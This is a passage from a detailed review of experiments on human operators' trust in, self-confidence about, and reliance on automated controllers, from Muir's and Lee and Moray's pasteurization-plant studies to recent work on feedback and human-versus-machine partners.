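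However, the statistics are too weak to establish any order. If Muir and Moray used one set of ratings from each operator at each point, as Lee did, each regression was fitted to only six sets of ratings. With six people, three columns of random numbers would together explain 60% of the variation in trust on average. The three bases were probably also highly correlated, as competence and responsibility were, so small differences in the ratings could have decided which came first.

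Even with many more operators, the method would not directly measure how one person's trust develops, because the regressions compare people with each other at one moment. Faith predicts trust at the first session if operators with more faith also have more trust. Suppose that by the end of training every operator gives the pump 90 for faith, while their trust ranges from 70 to 95. Faith can then no longer predict who trusts the pump more, though it may still be the main reason each of them trusts it. To see whether the basis of trust changes, researchers would need to follow many individuals' ratings over time, or change one basis and measure the effect on trust.

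### Trust and monitoring

*Trust in automation. Part II* reports that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Sheridan and Hennessy's group had expected this.

An operator who trusts a sound pump and checks it less can give more attention to the heater, which always needs it, but he will also be slower to notice if the pump goes wrong. Whether less monitoring is a mistake depends on how often the pump fails, how quickly a failure does harm and what else needs watching.

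Trust may lead an operator to check less, but checking less may also preserve his trust, because he misses small errors that would have lowered it. The mode of control could also link distrust to more monitoring. An operator who runs the pump by hand has to watch the vat to choose the next flow rate, however much he trusts the pump. If people who distrusted the pump ran it by hand more often, they would have monitored it more for that reason alone.

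### Trust and use

The best-known result of the experiments is the "high positive correlation" that *Trust in automation. Part II* reports between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. The paper's summary does not give a coefficient. It adds that operators used automation they trusted, and rejected automation they distrusted and did the task by hand instead.

Muir had predicted this, but it is surprising given how little the operators used the automation. In the first experiment, they kept the pump in automatic mode only 11.67% of the time on average. Either they distrusted the pump during most of the experiment, or they often ran it by hand although they trusted it. The second seems quite possible, because they had trained for a long time, had a bonus to think about, and were scoring 97.3% with mostly manual control.

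Very different patterns of use could produce the same average. If all six operators used automatic mode for their four runs with the fault-free plant and ran the other eight plants by hand, automatic mode would be used in 24 of the 216 runs, or 11.1%. The figure would also be 11.1% if five operators never used automatic mode and the sixth used it for 24 of his 36 runs. In the first case, every operator adjusts his use to how well the pump works. In the second, one operator accounts for all the use, and if he also gives high ratings, trust and use will be correlated across the whole set of runs. The first pattern would interest a pump designer much more.

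The meaning of a high correlation therefore depends on which numbers go into it. Lee, who followed the original statistical methods, pooled all the operators' runs. If Muir and Moray did the same, the first experiment gave them 216 pairs of ratings and times, but from only six people. Taking one average per operator avoids the drawbacks of pooling described earlier but leaves only six pairs. If those six pairs had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from just below 0 to 0.98.

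Another problem is that the operators rated their trust after each run, when they had already chosen how to control the pump. A correlation between a rating and the run before it therefore cannot show that trust came first. An operator who has just left the pump in automatic for a whole run may rate it highly partly because the run went well, or because a low rating would make his choice look foolish. A better test would be whether the rating after one run predicts the choice of mode in the next.

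Another difficulty is that Muir and Moray did not vary trust separately from the pump's accuracy, so the invented example of Arun, Beth and Carl applies here too. If a pump with a constant control error keeps delivering 22 litres a second when the controller requests 20, the vat will slowly empty. An operator who notices this can switch to manual and request 18.2. He will probably also rate the pump as less trustworthy. His trust and his use of automatic mode have both fallen, but the emptying vat alone gave him reason to switch.

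This example also shows a mismatch between the measures of trust and use. The trust questions were about the pump, but use was measured as time with the automatic controller. An operator who switches to manual stops using the controller but still has to work with the same inaccurate pump. He might trust the controller's choice of target and distrust the pump's delivery, or the other way round. Lee saw the risk of confusion in a later version of the experiment, where participants who took "the pump system" to mean the automatic controller or the whole plant were told to think of the pump itself.

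An experiment could separate trust from accuracy by giving all operators the same pump but telling some that its record was excellent and others that it was poor. If the first group trusted it more and used it more, the difference could not be due to the pump. Körber and colleagues tried something similar with drivers in 2018. Lee reports that introductory information meant to encourage trust in an automated driving system changed how much drivers relied on it. Such information might affect behaviour without changing trust, for instance by hinting at what the experimenter wants, but this design rules out differences in the machine as the cause.

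### Predicting who will do the work

Muir and Moray suggested that ratings of trust, together with the properties of the machine that determine trust, could be used to predict and optimise the dynamic allocation of functions. This is the way tasks shift between person and machine during the work. For instance, a plant's designer might learn that a variable error of a certain size will cause most operators to take over the pump. The designer could then repair the pump, or plan for operators who will be too busy with it to attend to an alarm elsewhere.

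The suggestion includes two kinds of prediction, and only one of them requires trust. A designer who knows that operators abandon pumps with variable errors can predict their behaviour from the errors without asking about trust. A trust rating is useful for prediction if it improves on this. For example, he might use it to predict which of two operators will take over the same faulty pump, or on which day one operator will do so. The high correlation does not show that this would work, because part or all of it may come from differences between good pumps and bad ones. The designer would need to know whether trust still correlates with use when the pump stays the same.

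To find the best division of work, a designer also needs to know whether the operator or the controller does the job better. The six operators ran the pump by hand almost nine-tenths of the time and scored 97.3%, so using the automation more could have raised their score by at most 2.7 percentage points. It might have spared them some effort, or it might have lowered the score. Persuading them to trust the pump's automation more, and so to use it more, would not obviously have improved the plant.

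## How trust falls after a fault and recovers: Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment

Each of Muir's nine plants was good or bad from start to finish, so her first experiment could show little about how trust changes when a machine that has worked well suddenly goes wrong. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this in an experiment published in 1992. They let people get used to one plant and then made a pump fail, asking them to rate their trust after every trial.

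### One plant and two faults

Operators could run each of the two pumps and the heater in Lee and Moray's pasteurization plant manually or automatically, whereas Muir's operators could switch only the pump. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the schedule as 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. Raeth and Reising add that the participants were inexperienced and that the data came at six-minute intervals, so the 60 trials would have taken about six hours. The training would have lasted only an hour, while Muir trained her engineers for at least seven sessions.

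The pump failed to respond accurately on two occasions. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) report in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* that one fault lasted for a single trial and the other for all the trials on another day. Yang and colleagues put the faults at trials 26 and 40. These accounts are consistent if each day had about 20 trials, in which case the longer fault would have begun around the start of the third day and lasted until the end of the experiment.

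The faults came in four sizes, averaging 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% of the value the operator had set. If the operator asked for 20 litres a second, a 15% fault would deliver about 17 or 23, and a 35% fault about 13 or 27. Moray later explained to Raeth and Reising that each fault combined a constant error with random variation, so operators could correct for only part of it. All four were larger than the 10% constant error that Jieun Lee used when she repeated Muir's experiment.

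After each trial, the participants rated the plant on a ten-point scale. The instructions asked them to assess "the plant's performance" in terms of its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues point out that this wording may have encouraged people to base their trust on performance alone. The instructions may therefore account for some of the connection between trust and performance in the results.

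The design still has a large advantage over Muir's for studying changes in trust. Lee and Moray decided when the pump would fail and had ratings from the same people before and after. If trust falls at exactly those trials, the fault is by far the most likely cause. The same reasoning does not apply to the use of automation, because the operators chose their own modes, and Lee and Moray thought that choice depended on self-confidence as well as trust.

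### The course of trust

Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell a long way after each fault. In his 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which includes this experiment, John Lee reports that the effects of both the one-off and the continuing fault were spread over several trials. On the trial after the one-off fault, the pump was as accurate as ever, but the operators did not yet trust it as much as before.

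Lee and Moray used an ordinary regression to identify what caused trust to change. But a regression that predicts each trust rating from the same trial's events treats the trial after a fault like any other good trial, so it would predict that trust recovers at once. To describe the delay in recovery, they used time series analysis, a set of methods for data in which each value may depend on earlier ones.

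### The trust transfer function

Engineers use the term "transfer function" for a rule that converts a series of inputs into a series of outputs. In Lee and Moray's trust transfer function, the inputs are the plant's performance and the pump's faults, and the output is the operator's trust. Raeth and Reising give the fitted coefficients. With the multiplications done and the results rounded, the equation is:

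Trust now = 0.570 × trust on the last trial − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault on the last trial + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance on the last trial + random error

Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance is a percentage of the best that the operator and the automation could achieve together. The fault variable is 0 when the pump works and 1 to 4 for the four sizes of fault, from smallest to largest.

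The first term carries 57% of the previous trial's trust into the current trial, so trust changes slowly. An operator who trusted the plant a great deal six minutes ago will still trust it fairly well after a bad trial.

The second term is the immediate effect of a fault. The smallest fault lowers trust by 0.74 points and the largest by 2.96. The performance terms separately cover any harm the fault does to production. Performance would have to fall by about 12 percentage points to lower trust by 0.74 on its own. The equation is therefore consistent with Muir and Moray's finding that signs of incompetence lower trust even when the plant's output does not suffer.

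The last trial's fault has a plus sign because it offsets part of the loss carried over by the first term, not because an earlier fault increases trust. A fault of size 1 lowers trust by 0.74, and the first term alone would carry a loss of 0.42 into the next trial. The third term adds back 0.30, which leaves a loss of about 0.13. So once the pump works again, only about a sixth of the fault's direct effect remains after one trial.

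The performance terms work the same way. A fall of 10 points in performance lowers trust by 0.62 immediately. If performance then returns to normal, a loss of 0.22 remains on the next trial. After that, the remaining effects of both faults and performance changes shrink by 43% with each trial.

Lee and Moray tested how many past trials their model needed. Raeth and Reising explain that the software fitted models with progressively more history, and that going back two or three trials did not improve the fit. An old fault still affects trust, because trust on the last trial depended partly on the trust before it, but the effect shrinks rapidly. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for air traffic management, write that under the model only the one or two most recent experiences matter during work, which is a reasonable approximation.

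More recent work supports the general form of the equation. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) found that a model with a single rate of decay was a reasonable approximation for every participant.

### A worked example

The table applies the fitted coefficients to two invented cases. In both, performance has been steady at 80% for a long time, which gives a trust of 9.1. A 30% fault (coded as 3) then cuts performance to 60%. In the first case, the fault lasts for one trial and performance then returns immediately to 80%. In the second, the fault stays, but the operator gradually learns to work around it and brings performance back to 80% by the fifth trial.

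| Trial | One-off fault: performance | One-off fault: trust | Continuing fault: performance | Continuing fault: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 80% | 9.1 | 80% | 9.1 |
| 1 | 60% | 5.7 | 60% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 80% | 8.3 | 65% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 80% | 8.6 | 70% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 80% | 8.8 | 75% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 80% | 9.0 | 80% | 5.7 |
| 6 | 80% | 9.0 | 80% | 5.8 |

For the first trial with the fault, the sum is 0.570 × 9.1 for the earlier trust, minus 0.740 × 3 for the fault, plus 0.062 × 60 for the current performance, minus 0.013 × 80 for the earlier performance, which comes to about 5.7.

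After the one-off fault, performance recovers completely in one trial, while trust regains about three-quarters of what it lost in that trial and most of the rest over the next three or four. An individual operator could hardly report the last part of this recovery, because someone who rates in whole numbers would give a 9 for both 8.6 and 9.1. It would show up only in an average over several people.

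When the fault continues, trust keeps falling after the first trial even though performance has started to improve. It then rises while the pump is still faulty and levels off at about 6.0. This partial recovery depends entirely on how well the operator works around the fault. If performance stayed at 60%, trust would keep falling until it reached about 3.7.

The lasting gap between 6.0 and 9.1 is not a sign of an unforgiving operator, because the pump is still delivering the wrong flow.

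### Limits of the equation

The coefficients describe the conditions that Lee and Moray tested and do not extend far beyond them. For any steady performance above about 88%, the equation gives a trust rating above 10, the maximum on the scale. Raeth and Reising faced a similar problem when they adapted the equation for fighter pilots, who might encounter anything from a perfect system to a complete failure. They added codes for 0% and 100% faults and acknowledged that no experimental data supported the addition.

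The coding of the faults is also crude. It treats the step from 15% to 20% as equal to the step from 20% to 30%, although the second is twice as large. The equation makes the immediate effect of a 35% fault four times that of a 15% fault, but this ratio depends partly on the coding and only partly on how operators responded. A different coding would have produced a different relationship between the size of a fault and the loss of trust.

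The performance coefficients are harder to interpret causally than the fault coefficients. Lee and Moray chose when the pump failed, but performance depended on what the operators did. A tired operator may both run the plant badly and give it low ratings, and in the equation the low ratings would look like an effect of the plant's performance.

Other operators' trust might also depend on more of a machine's past performance. John Lee suggested to Raeth and Reising that, in his data, trials before the last one had too little effect to matter, and they noted that his participants were inexperienced. They supposed that experienced pilots consider more of an aid's record and therefore react less to a single failure. This seems plausible, but they tested it only in a computer simulation that had it built in as an assumption.

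### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and Moray also renamed the bases of trust that Muir had taken from Rempel and colleagues. Predictability, dependability and faith became performance, process and purpose, and Lee and See organized their 2004 review around the new names.

- Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliably and how well it does it.
- Process is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation and the operator's goals.
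- Purpose is what its designers built it to do.

The old names, which psychologists had chosen for couples, describe an operator's confidence, while the new ones describe the information about the machine that this confidence is based on. The new names suit a pump better because a pump has a mechanism and an intended use but no character or motives.

The new scheme changes the groupings as well as the names. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) places predictability and ability under performance, and dependability and understandability under process. Muir had put competence and predictability in different dimensions of her table. When the two are combined, a consistently wrong pump performs poorly, however predictable it is.

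The three kinds of information can lead to different expectations after the same fault. Suppose a pump delivers 30% too much for one trial. An operator who knows only its performance has seen one failure in 26 trials and can't tell whether another is coming. If she learns that air in the pipe caused the fault and has cleared, she knows something about the process and can reasonably trust the pump again at once. If she learns that the designers intended the pump for a much thicker liquid, she knows something about its purpose and should expect more trouble.

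Lee and Moray's participants had little information about the system's process or purpose. Dekarske and colleagues note that people who get no explanation of a fault can judge the system only by its performance. The trust transfer function includes only faults and performance, so it can't show how much process and purpose matter.

They probably do matter in one example from air traffic control. Kelly and colleagues describe an alarm that warns controllers when aircraft are on course to come too close to each other. Controllers came to accept the alarm and rely on it, although it had known reliability problems. Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers will trust imperfect automation if they understand its limitations and can see its benefits. The evidence is mainly that controllers accepted the alarm, and they might have done so without trusting it very much. Still, anyone judging by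 its errors alone would have expected controllers to reject it.

### Slow recovery and betrayal

Muir predicted that trust in a machine would fall sharply after the machine failed and return slowly, as trust between people does after a betrayal. Lee and Moray's participants did lose trust sharply, and they needed more than one good trial to regain it. But anyone who learns from experience would also regain trust slowly, even without feeling betrayed.

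Suppose an operator judges a pump only by counting its good and bad trials. She starts with no opinion, which we can represent as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After 25 good trials, she estimates that the pump works 96.3% of the time. It then fails once, and her estimate falls to 92.9%. She needs another 26 good trials to return to 96.3%. This is a simple form of Bayesian inference, which *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) applies to people working with robots.

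Her trust recovers far more slowly than in the worked example, where trust is almost back to normal after four good trials. It also falls much less after the failure. The operators in the experiment behaved more like people who pay most attention to recent events, which makes sense if a pump's condition can change from one day to the next. They were not especially slow to regain trust compared with either kind of learner. In the fitted equation, the direct effect of a fault fades faster than it would if trust were a plain average that carried over 57% of its value from trial to trial.

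Large falls and small rises in trust are not good evidence of betrayal either. An operator who rates a pump 9 on a scale from 1 to 10 can raise her rating by only one point but can lower it by eight. She also learns more from the first fault than from the twenty-fifth good trial in a row, because she expected the good trial. Yang and colleagues also found that failures affected trust more than successes did in a study of 75 people using a decision aid, and the same explanation may account for some of that difference.

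Betrayal would be a better explanation if a fault permanently lowered trust. For example, two operators might have seen the same good performance for the last 20 trials, but one might still trust the pump less because of a much earlier failure. The trust transfer function has no term for this, so in the model trust returns completely if the pump works well for long enough, whatever happened earlier.

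However, this experiment was poorly suited to detecting a permanent loss of trust. Only about 13 good trials came between the one-off fault and the continuing fault. If the continuing fault lasted until the end, participants had no chance to regain trust after it. Raeth and Reising report that Victor Riley's experiments, published in 1994, gave some indication that trust may never recover completely.

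Even a lasting reluctance to use a machine can have a practical explanation. Riley suggested to Raeth and Reising that a pilot who can do an automated task by hand will turn the automation off quickly when it fails and be slow to turn it back on when it recovers. If the automation mainly saves him effort, using it too soon may be much worse for him than waiting a little longer. He could behave this way without ever having trusted or distrusted the machine as he would a person.

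Lee and Moray's results are compatible with Muir's analogy but can be explained without it. None of their participants ran the plant with a human colleague who made the same errors, so the experiment can't show whether trust in a person would have recovered more slowly.

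## Trust weighed against self-confidence, 1992 to 2000

An operator deciding how to run a pump compares automatic control with manual control, and her trust in the automation concerns only the first. Muir's engineering students, who mostly ran the pump by hand, may have trusted the automatic controller but had more confidence in their own control.

Lee and Moray therefore also asked operators to rate their self-confidence in controlling the plant by hand. They proposed that operators tend towards automatic control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and towards manual control when it does not.

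### Two operators with the same trust

Suppose Dina and Ed both rate their trust in the pump's automatic controller at 7 out of 10. Dina has run the plant for years and rates her confidence in her own manual control at 9. Ed is new and rates his at 4. Under the rule, Dina runs the pump by hand and Ed leaves it in automatic. The table shows what happens in normal running and after two separate faults, one in the controller and one that makes the pump harder to run by hand.

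| Situation | Dina's trust and self-confidence | Dina's mode | Ed's trust and self-confidence | Ed's mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 7 and 9 | Manual | 7 and 4 | Automatic |
| Fault in automatic control | 5 and 9 | Manual | 5 and 4 | Automatic |
| Fault in manual control | 7 and 6 | Automatic | 7 and 2 | Automatic |

Measurements of trust alone would not explain these operators' choices. The fault in automatic control lowers their trust, but neither changes mode, because Dina was already working by hand and Ed still trusts the controller more than he trusts himself. The fault in manual control does not change their trust, yet Dina switches to automatic control.

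Self-confidence helps to predict one person's choices only if it changes. If Ed's self-confidence stays at 4 all day, his trust minus his self-confidence is always his trust rating minus 4, so it correlates with his use of the controller exactly as trust alone does. To test the rule within a person, researchers therefore need something that changes self-confidence, such as a fault in manual control.

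### Lee and Moray's model of use

John Lee's 1992 thesis describes four experiments with the pasteurization plant. The first produced the trust transfer function. In the second, which he and Moray published in 1994, operators rated their trust and their self-confidence while choosing manual or automatic control for each of the two pumps and the heater. Lee and Moray's research on these choices included faults that disturbed manual control and faults that ruled out automatic control.

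Operators' choices corresponded to their trust and self-confidence taken together. To describe how the choices changed from trial to trial, Lee and Moray again used a time series model. In outline, it is:

Use now = part of the use on the last trial + the effect of trust minus self-confidence + individual bias + random error

Use again means the share of time spent in automatic mode. The model includes use on the previous trial because operators tend to keep doing what they did before. It includes individual bias because some people use automation more than others who give the same ratings.

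Suppose, with invented weights, that 60% of Ed's use of automatic control carries over from the previous trial, that each point of trust above self-confidence adds 4 percentage points and each point below subtracts 4, and that his bias adds 20. With trust at 7 and self-confidence at 4, his use settles at 80%, because 0.6 × 80 + 4 × 3 + 20 = 80. A bad fault then lowers his trust to 3 for the remaining trials. His use falls to 64% on the next trial, then to 54% and 49%, and eventually settles at 40%. For two trials after the fault, he still uses automatic control more than half the time, although he trusts it less than he trusts himself.

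If Ed's bias were 8 instead of 20, the same ratings of 7 and 4 would produce only 50% use. Equal trust and self-confidence would produce 20%. In the model, then, operators can differ in the point at which they use the two modes equally. The simple rule puts that point at equal trust and self-confidence for everyone.

The model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use, depending on the controller. These figures are high for research on human choices, but they describe the complete model, including past use and individual bias, so they don't measure how much trust and self-confidence contributed.

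That contribution could be much smaller. If five of ten operators always used manual control and the other five always used automatic, the previous trial would predict the next one perfectly. A model with a term for past use would then account for all the variance, even if the operators had filled in their trust ratings at random. But trust shouldn't be credited only with the variance that past use leaves unexplained. An operator may have used automatic control on the last trial because she trusted it then, in which case the term for past use includes an earlier effect of trust.

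In the third experiment in Lee's thesis, the model again described operators' use of automation under different fault conditions. Operators' individual biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation, so the bias term had a psychological meaning as well as improving the model's fit. Bias may even include some trust, in the sense of a standing opinion of automation that the ratings of this particular plant did not capture.

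In the fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, as Muir and Moray had also found. This suggests another reason why trust may not predict the control mode. An operator who doubts a controller can leave it in automatic and watch it more closely, so her distrust affects where she looks but not the recorded mode. Lee also examined the order in which operators looked at different information and found that certain patterns were associated with poor performance.

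### Persisting with manual control

Under the rule, operators should switch in either direction when the balance between trust and self-confidence changes. Lee and Moray (1992) reported in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* that operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when disturbances affected their ability to control the plant by hand. The others kept to manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure.

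Effort does not explain this, because switching on the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command. Lee and Moray concluded that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. They expected operators to take over effectively from a faulty controller but to fail to switch to a sound one when they were in difficulty themselves.

"Inertia" describes only part of this result. Inertia would keep an operator in whichever mode she was using, and the term for past use in the time series model applies to both modes, but the experiment found persistence only in manual control. The comparison was uneven, though, because an operator has little choice but to take over when the automatic controller can't work, whereas she can always try a little longer when she is struggling by hand. In a fairer test, with both modes equally bad but neither impossible to use, operators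 might persist with automatic control too.

The rule could still be right if the operators' self-confidence fell more slowly than their performance. An operator who blames a disturbance for the falling level in the vat may still believe she is good at running the pump. But she may also keep manual control for reasons other than self-confidence. She may be too busy with the emergency to reconsider the mode, or reluctant to hand over a plant that is already unstable.

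*Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, draws nearly the opposite lesson from research with the pasteurization plant. According to the study, participants used automation when they could no longer manage by hand, for instance during faults, and found it useful despite its low reliability. Both accounts may be right, for different faults or different operators. The disagreement is a good reason not to treat the manual bias as a general fact about people, especially since paper mill operators and Airbus A320 pilots erred in opposite directions.

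The finding still matters to designers, who cannot safely assume that an operator in trouble will turn to an automatic controller just because it is available and easy to switch on. A prompt might help, since the military aviators described earlier accepted prompts more often when their workload was heavier.

### Reliability, workload and risk

Neville Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh examined trust and self-confidence again in 2000, using a simulated heating system and automation of varying reliability. Patton reports that reliability affected people's trust but not their self-confidence. This suggests that ratings of trust and self-confidence measure different things. It also means that when only the machine's reliability varies, the difference between the two ratings adds little information to the trust ratings.

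People were also more self-confident if they had done the task by hand before using the automation. Under Lee and Moray's rule, this should make them less willing to use the automation. But in a route-planning experiment that De Vries and colleagues published in 2003, trust was lower relative to self-confidence among people who had started with the automation. Because these results conflict, a trainer can't use them to decide whether to begin with manual or automatic control.

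In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999), the same three researchers, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, had already studied automation that can change its own level of control and has the authority to make decisions when time is short. They thought such systems necessary for safety but were not sure that people would accept them. Lee and Moray's rule applies poorly to these systems because, if the machine can take over by itself, the mode in use no longer shows which mode the operator prefers. She may also trust the machine to run the plant without trusting it to decide when to take over.

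Victor Riley's experiments in the 1990s tested a wider range of influences. According to Patton, Riley varied many conditions at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each. Riley found that people's use of automation was related to their self-confidence but not to how accurately they did the task by hand. Their self-confidence was a poor guide to their competence, so an operator could follow Lee and Moray's rule and still choose the worse mode.

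Riley found no effect of workload on the choice to use automation. Harris and colleagues found none in 1995 either, but they had only ten participants. These results are surprising, because people should want help more when they have more to do. One explanation is that people have to notice that a task has become too much for them before they can act on it.

The rule also leaves out risk. Suppose an operator rates her trust in a controller at 8 and her self-confidence at 7, but the controller's rare failures burn a whole vat of milk, while her own frequent errors only send some of it back for reheating. She has a good reason to stay in manual control. Parasuraman and Riley concluded in 1997 that trust, workload and risk can all influence the use of automation, but that their interactions and large differences between individuals make use hard to predict.

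### Patton's tests of the rule

Patton's 2023 thesis tested the rule with far more people than the early experiments did. In her first experiment, about 150 undergraduates watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. At the same time, they matched strings of letters that stood for package barcodes. They could switch on an alert that signaled when to dispatch the truck, but the alert was wrong on two of every 15 trucks. Everyone tried the task with and without the alert before choosing whether to use it.

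As the rule predicted, people who never switched the alert on had lower trust and higher self-confidence than the others, with a much larger gap between the two ratings. But the point at which people switched it on did not fit the rule. Average self-confidence was about 6.4 on a ten-point scale and average trust about 5.4, yet 55% of participants switched the alert on in the easy version of the task and 60% in the difficult one. A minority with very high self-confidence could have raised the average self-confidence, or many people may have used an alert that they trusted less than themselves.

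They may have had good reason to do so. When the milk pump is in automatic, the controller replaces the operator, so she has to choose between automatic and manual control. A student with the alert on can still watch the truck and dispatch it when he likes. The alert gives him additional information, which can be useful even if it is less reliable than his own judgment.

The order of practice also affected use. People who had started by hand had the alert on for 65% of choices, compared with 51% for those who had started with the alert. The gap between ratings of trust and self-confidence was almost the same in both groups, so the rule can't account for the result. Patton suggests that the alert's benefit may be more obvious to someone who has already tried to manage without it.

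For the other two experiments, Patton recruited participants online and asked them to find a hostile ship among several on a screen. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship or copied its movements, and an automated aid highlighted likely suspects. In the second experiment, with 50 participants, the aid raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. How often people used the aid correlated with trust (0.25) and with trust minus self-confidence (0.27), but neither correlation quite reached statistical significance. Some people with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid. As in Riley's work, people who did badly without help were no more likely to use it.

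The third experiment, with 86 participants, varied the number of ships more widely. With two ships, average trust and self-confidence were almost equal, and people used the aid 45% of the time. With 15 ships, trust was about one point higher than self-confidence on a five-point scale, and use rose to 78%. With 28 ships, both the gap and use were only slightly larger. This pattern is close to what Lee and Moray would have expected.

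The fall in self-confidence mattered more than the rise in trust, though. Average trust rose only from 3.2 with two ships to 3.5 with 28, while self-confidence fell from 3.3 to below 2.4. The growing number of ships may also have increased use directly. In a regression that included the number of ships, that number and self-confidence predicted use, but trust was no longer a significant predictor.

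Across the whole experiment, trust minus self-confidence had a correlation of 0.32 with use, which is about 10% of the variance. Self-confidence alone predicted use almost as well, with a correlation of −0.28, or about 8% of the variance. Patton also asked people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task. The combined answers, which should be the most direct measure of the comparison in the rule, predicted use slightly worse than the subtraction did, with a correlation of 0.24.

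These figures are not comparable with Lee and Moray's much higher 60.9% to 86.5%. Patton's 10% comes from the ratings alone, without terms for past use or individual bias. Her tasks were also different, and her participants had only minutes of practice, while Muir's had many hours. Still, the contrast makes it likely that a good part of the earlier model's success came from past use and bias.

### Which rating matters more

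Other recent studies disagree on whether trust or self-confidence matters more. In *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer tested the rule with an alarm system in 2019. According to Patton, people who trusted the system less than themselves did not always ignore it, and trust affected their reliance but self-confidence did not. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues, which suggests that self-confidence contributes more than confidence in the AI when people make decisions with AI help.

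The difference may lie partly in the kind of choice. Wiczorek and Meyer's alarm was always present, and people decided whether to follow it, whereas Patton's participants decided whether to switch an aid on. Judging whether a particular alarm is right is mainly a question of trust, but someone deciding whether to ask for help may think first about whether she needs any.

Carragher (2024) found a pattern consistent with the rule when people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. People with more trust in automation gained more accuracy from the system than people with less trust or more self-confidence. But a gain in accuracy is only indirect evidence of reliance, because it also depends on whether people follow the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

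If people misjudge their own ability, telling them how well they are doing might change their choices even if the machine stays the same. In *Feedback on system or operator performance*, Sarter and Lu (2019) tested whether feedback about the automation or about the operator better helps people notice changes in reliability and use automation appropriately. The experiment had only ten people in each of its two groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines feedback with automation whose reliability changes during use. It starts from the premise that trust and self-confidence govern reliance, which is a stronger claim than Patton's correlations support. Feedback could also improve reliance without changing trust. Dina might still rate her trust in the controller at 7 out of 10, but hand over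 the pump after learning that her self-confidence rating of 9 should have been 6.

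## Do people react to a machine's failures as to a person's? Comparisons from 2000 to 2026

Stephan Lewandowsky, Michael Mundy and Gerard Tan compared an automatic controller with a supposed human partner who made the same errors, which Lee and Moray had not done. *The dynamics of trust* (2000) reports their two experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. According to Lee and See, operators could run the pump themselves or delegate it, in one condition to an automatic controller and in another to what they thought was a second operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases, so any difference between the conditions came from what the operators believed about their partner.

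### Delegating to a colleague or a controller

In the first experiment, trust and delegation were related in the same way for both partners, but less strongly when operators thought their partner was human. This is odd for Muir's analogy, because trust, a concept borrowed from relationships between people, predicted behaviour better with a machine.

A weaker relationship doesn't necessarily mean trust mattered less. Imagine that operators rated the supposed colleague between 7 and 9, but the controller anywhere from 2 to 9. The ratings of the colleague would predict delegation less well, even if each point of trust had the same effect, because they would vary less.

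In the second experiment, operators also reported how trustworthy they thought they seemed to their partner. This differs from self-confidence. Dina, who rated her own manual control at 9 out of 10, might still suspect that her colleague thinks her careless. Operators who thought they seemed untrustworthy were more likely to hand the pump to the supposed colleague. How trustworthy they thought they seemed was unrelated to whether they handed it to the automatic controller, presumably because people do not worry about being judged by a controller.

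Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan suggested that responsibility could explain the differences. An operator who delegates to a controller may still feel responsible for the plant, so she hands over the pump only if she trusts the controller. With a colleague, she may feel that they share responsibility, so other considerations, such as politeness or a wish not to be blamed, can influence her decision more. The explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not vary responsibility separately from the kind of partner.

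### The expectation of a perfect machine

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and so judge their errors harshly. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) summarise the idea in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*: people know that they make mistakes themselves and make allowances for other people, but not for machines. Trust in a machine should therefore start higher than trust in a person but fall lower after a failure.

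*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

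The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. Suppose students learn that the aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a soldier. A student who therefore overrules the aid on shadowy slides has improved her calibration. Another may conclude only that the errors have an innocent cause, and follow the aid just as often on slides where it is likely to be wrong.

A steep loss of trust in a machine can also be rational. A student might be 90% sure that the aid is perfect and think that, if it isn't, it is broken and right only half the time. She therefore expects it to be right on 95% of slides. After a single error she knows it isn't perfect, and her estimate falls to 50%. If she had been equally sure that a human adviser was right about 95% of the time, one error would hardly have changed her estimate. She learns from evidence in the same way in both cases,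 but starts with different beliefs about how machines and people fail.

People differ in how strongly they hold such beliefs. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that separates high expectations of automation from the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were weakly correlated, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after an error.

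Dzindolet and colleagues had also compared human and automated aids directly in a 2002 study. According to Lee and See, people said they preferred the automated aid but were more likely to neglect it than a human one.

### Expert and novice advisers

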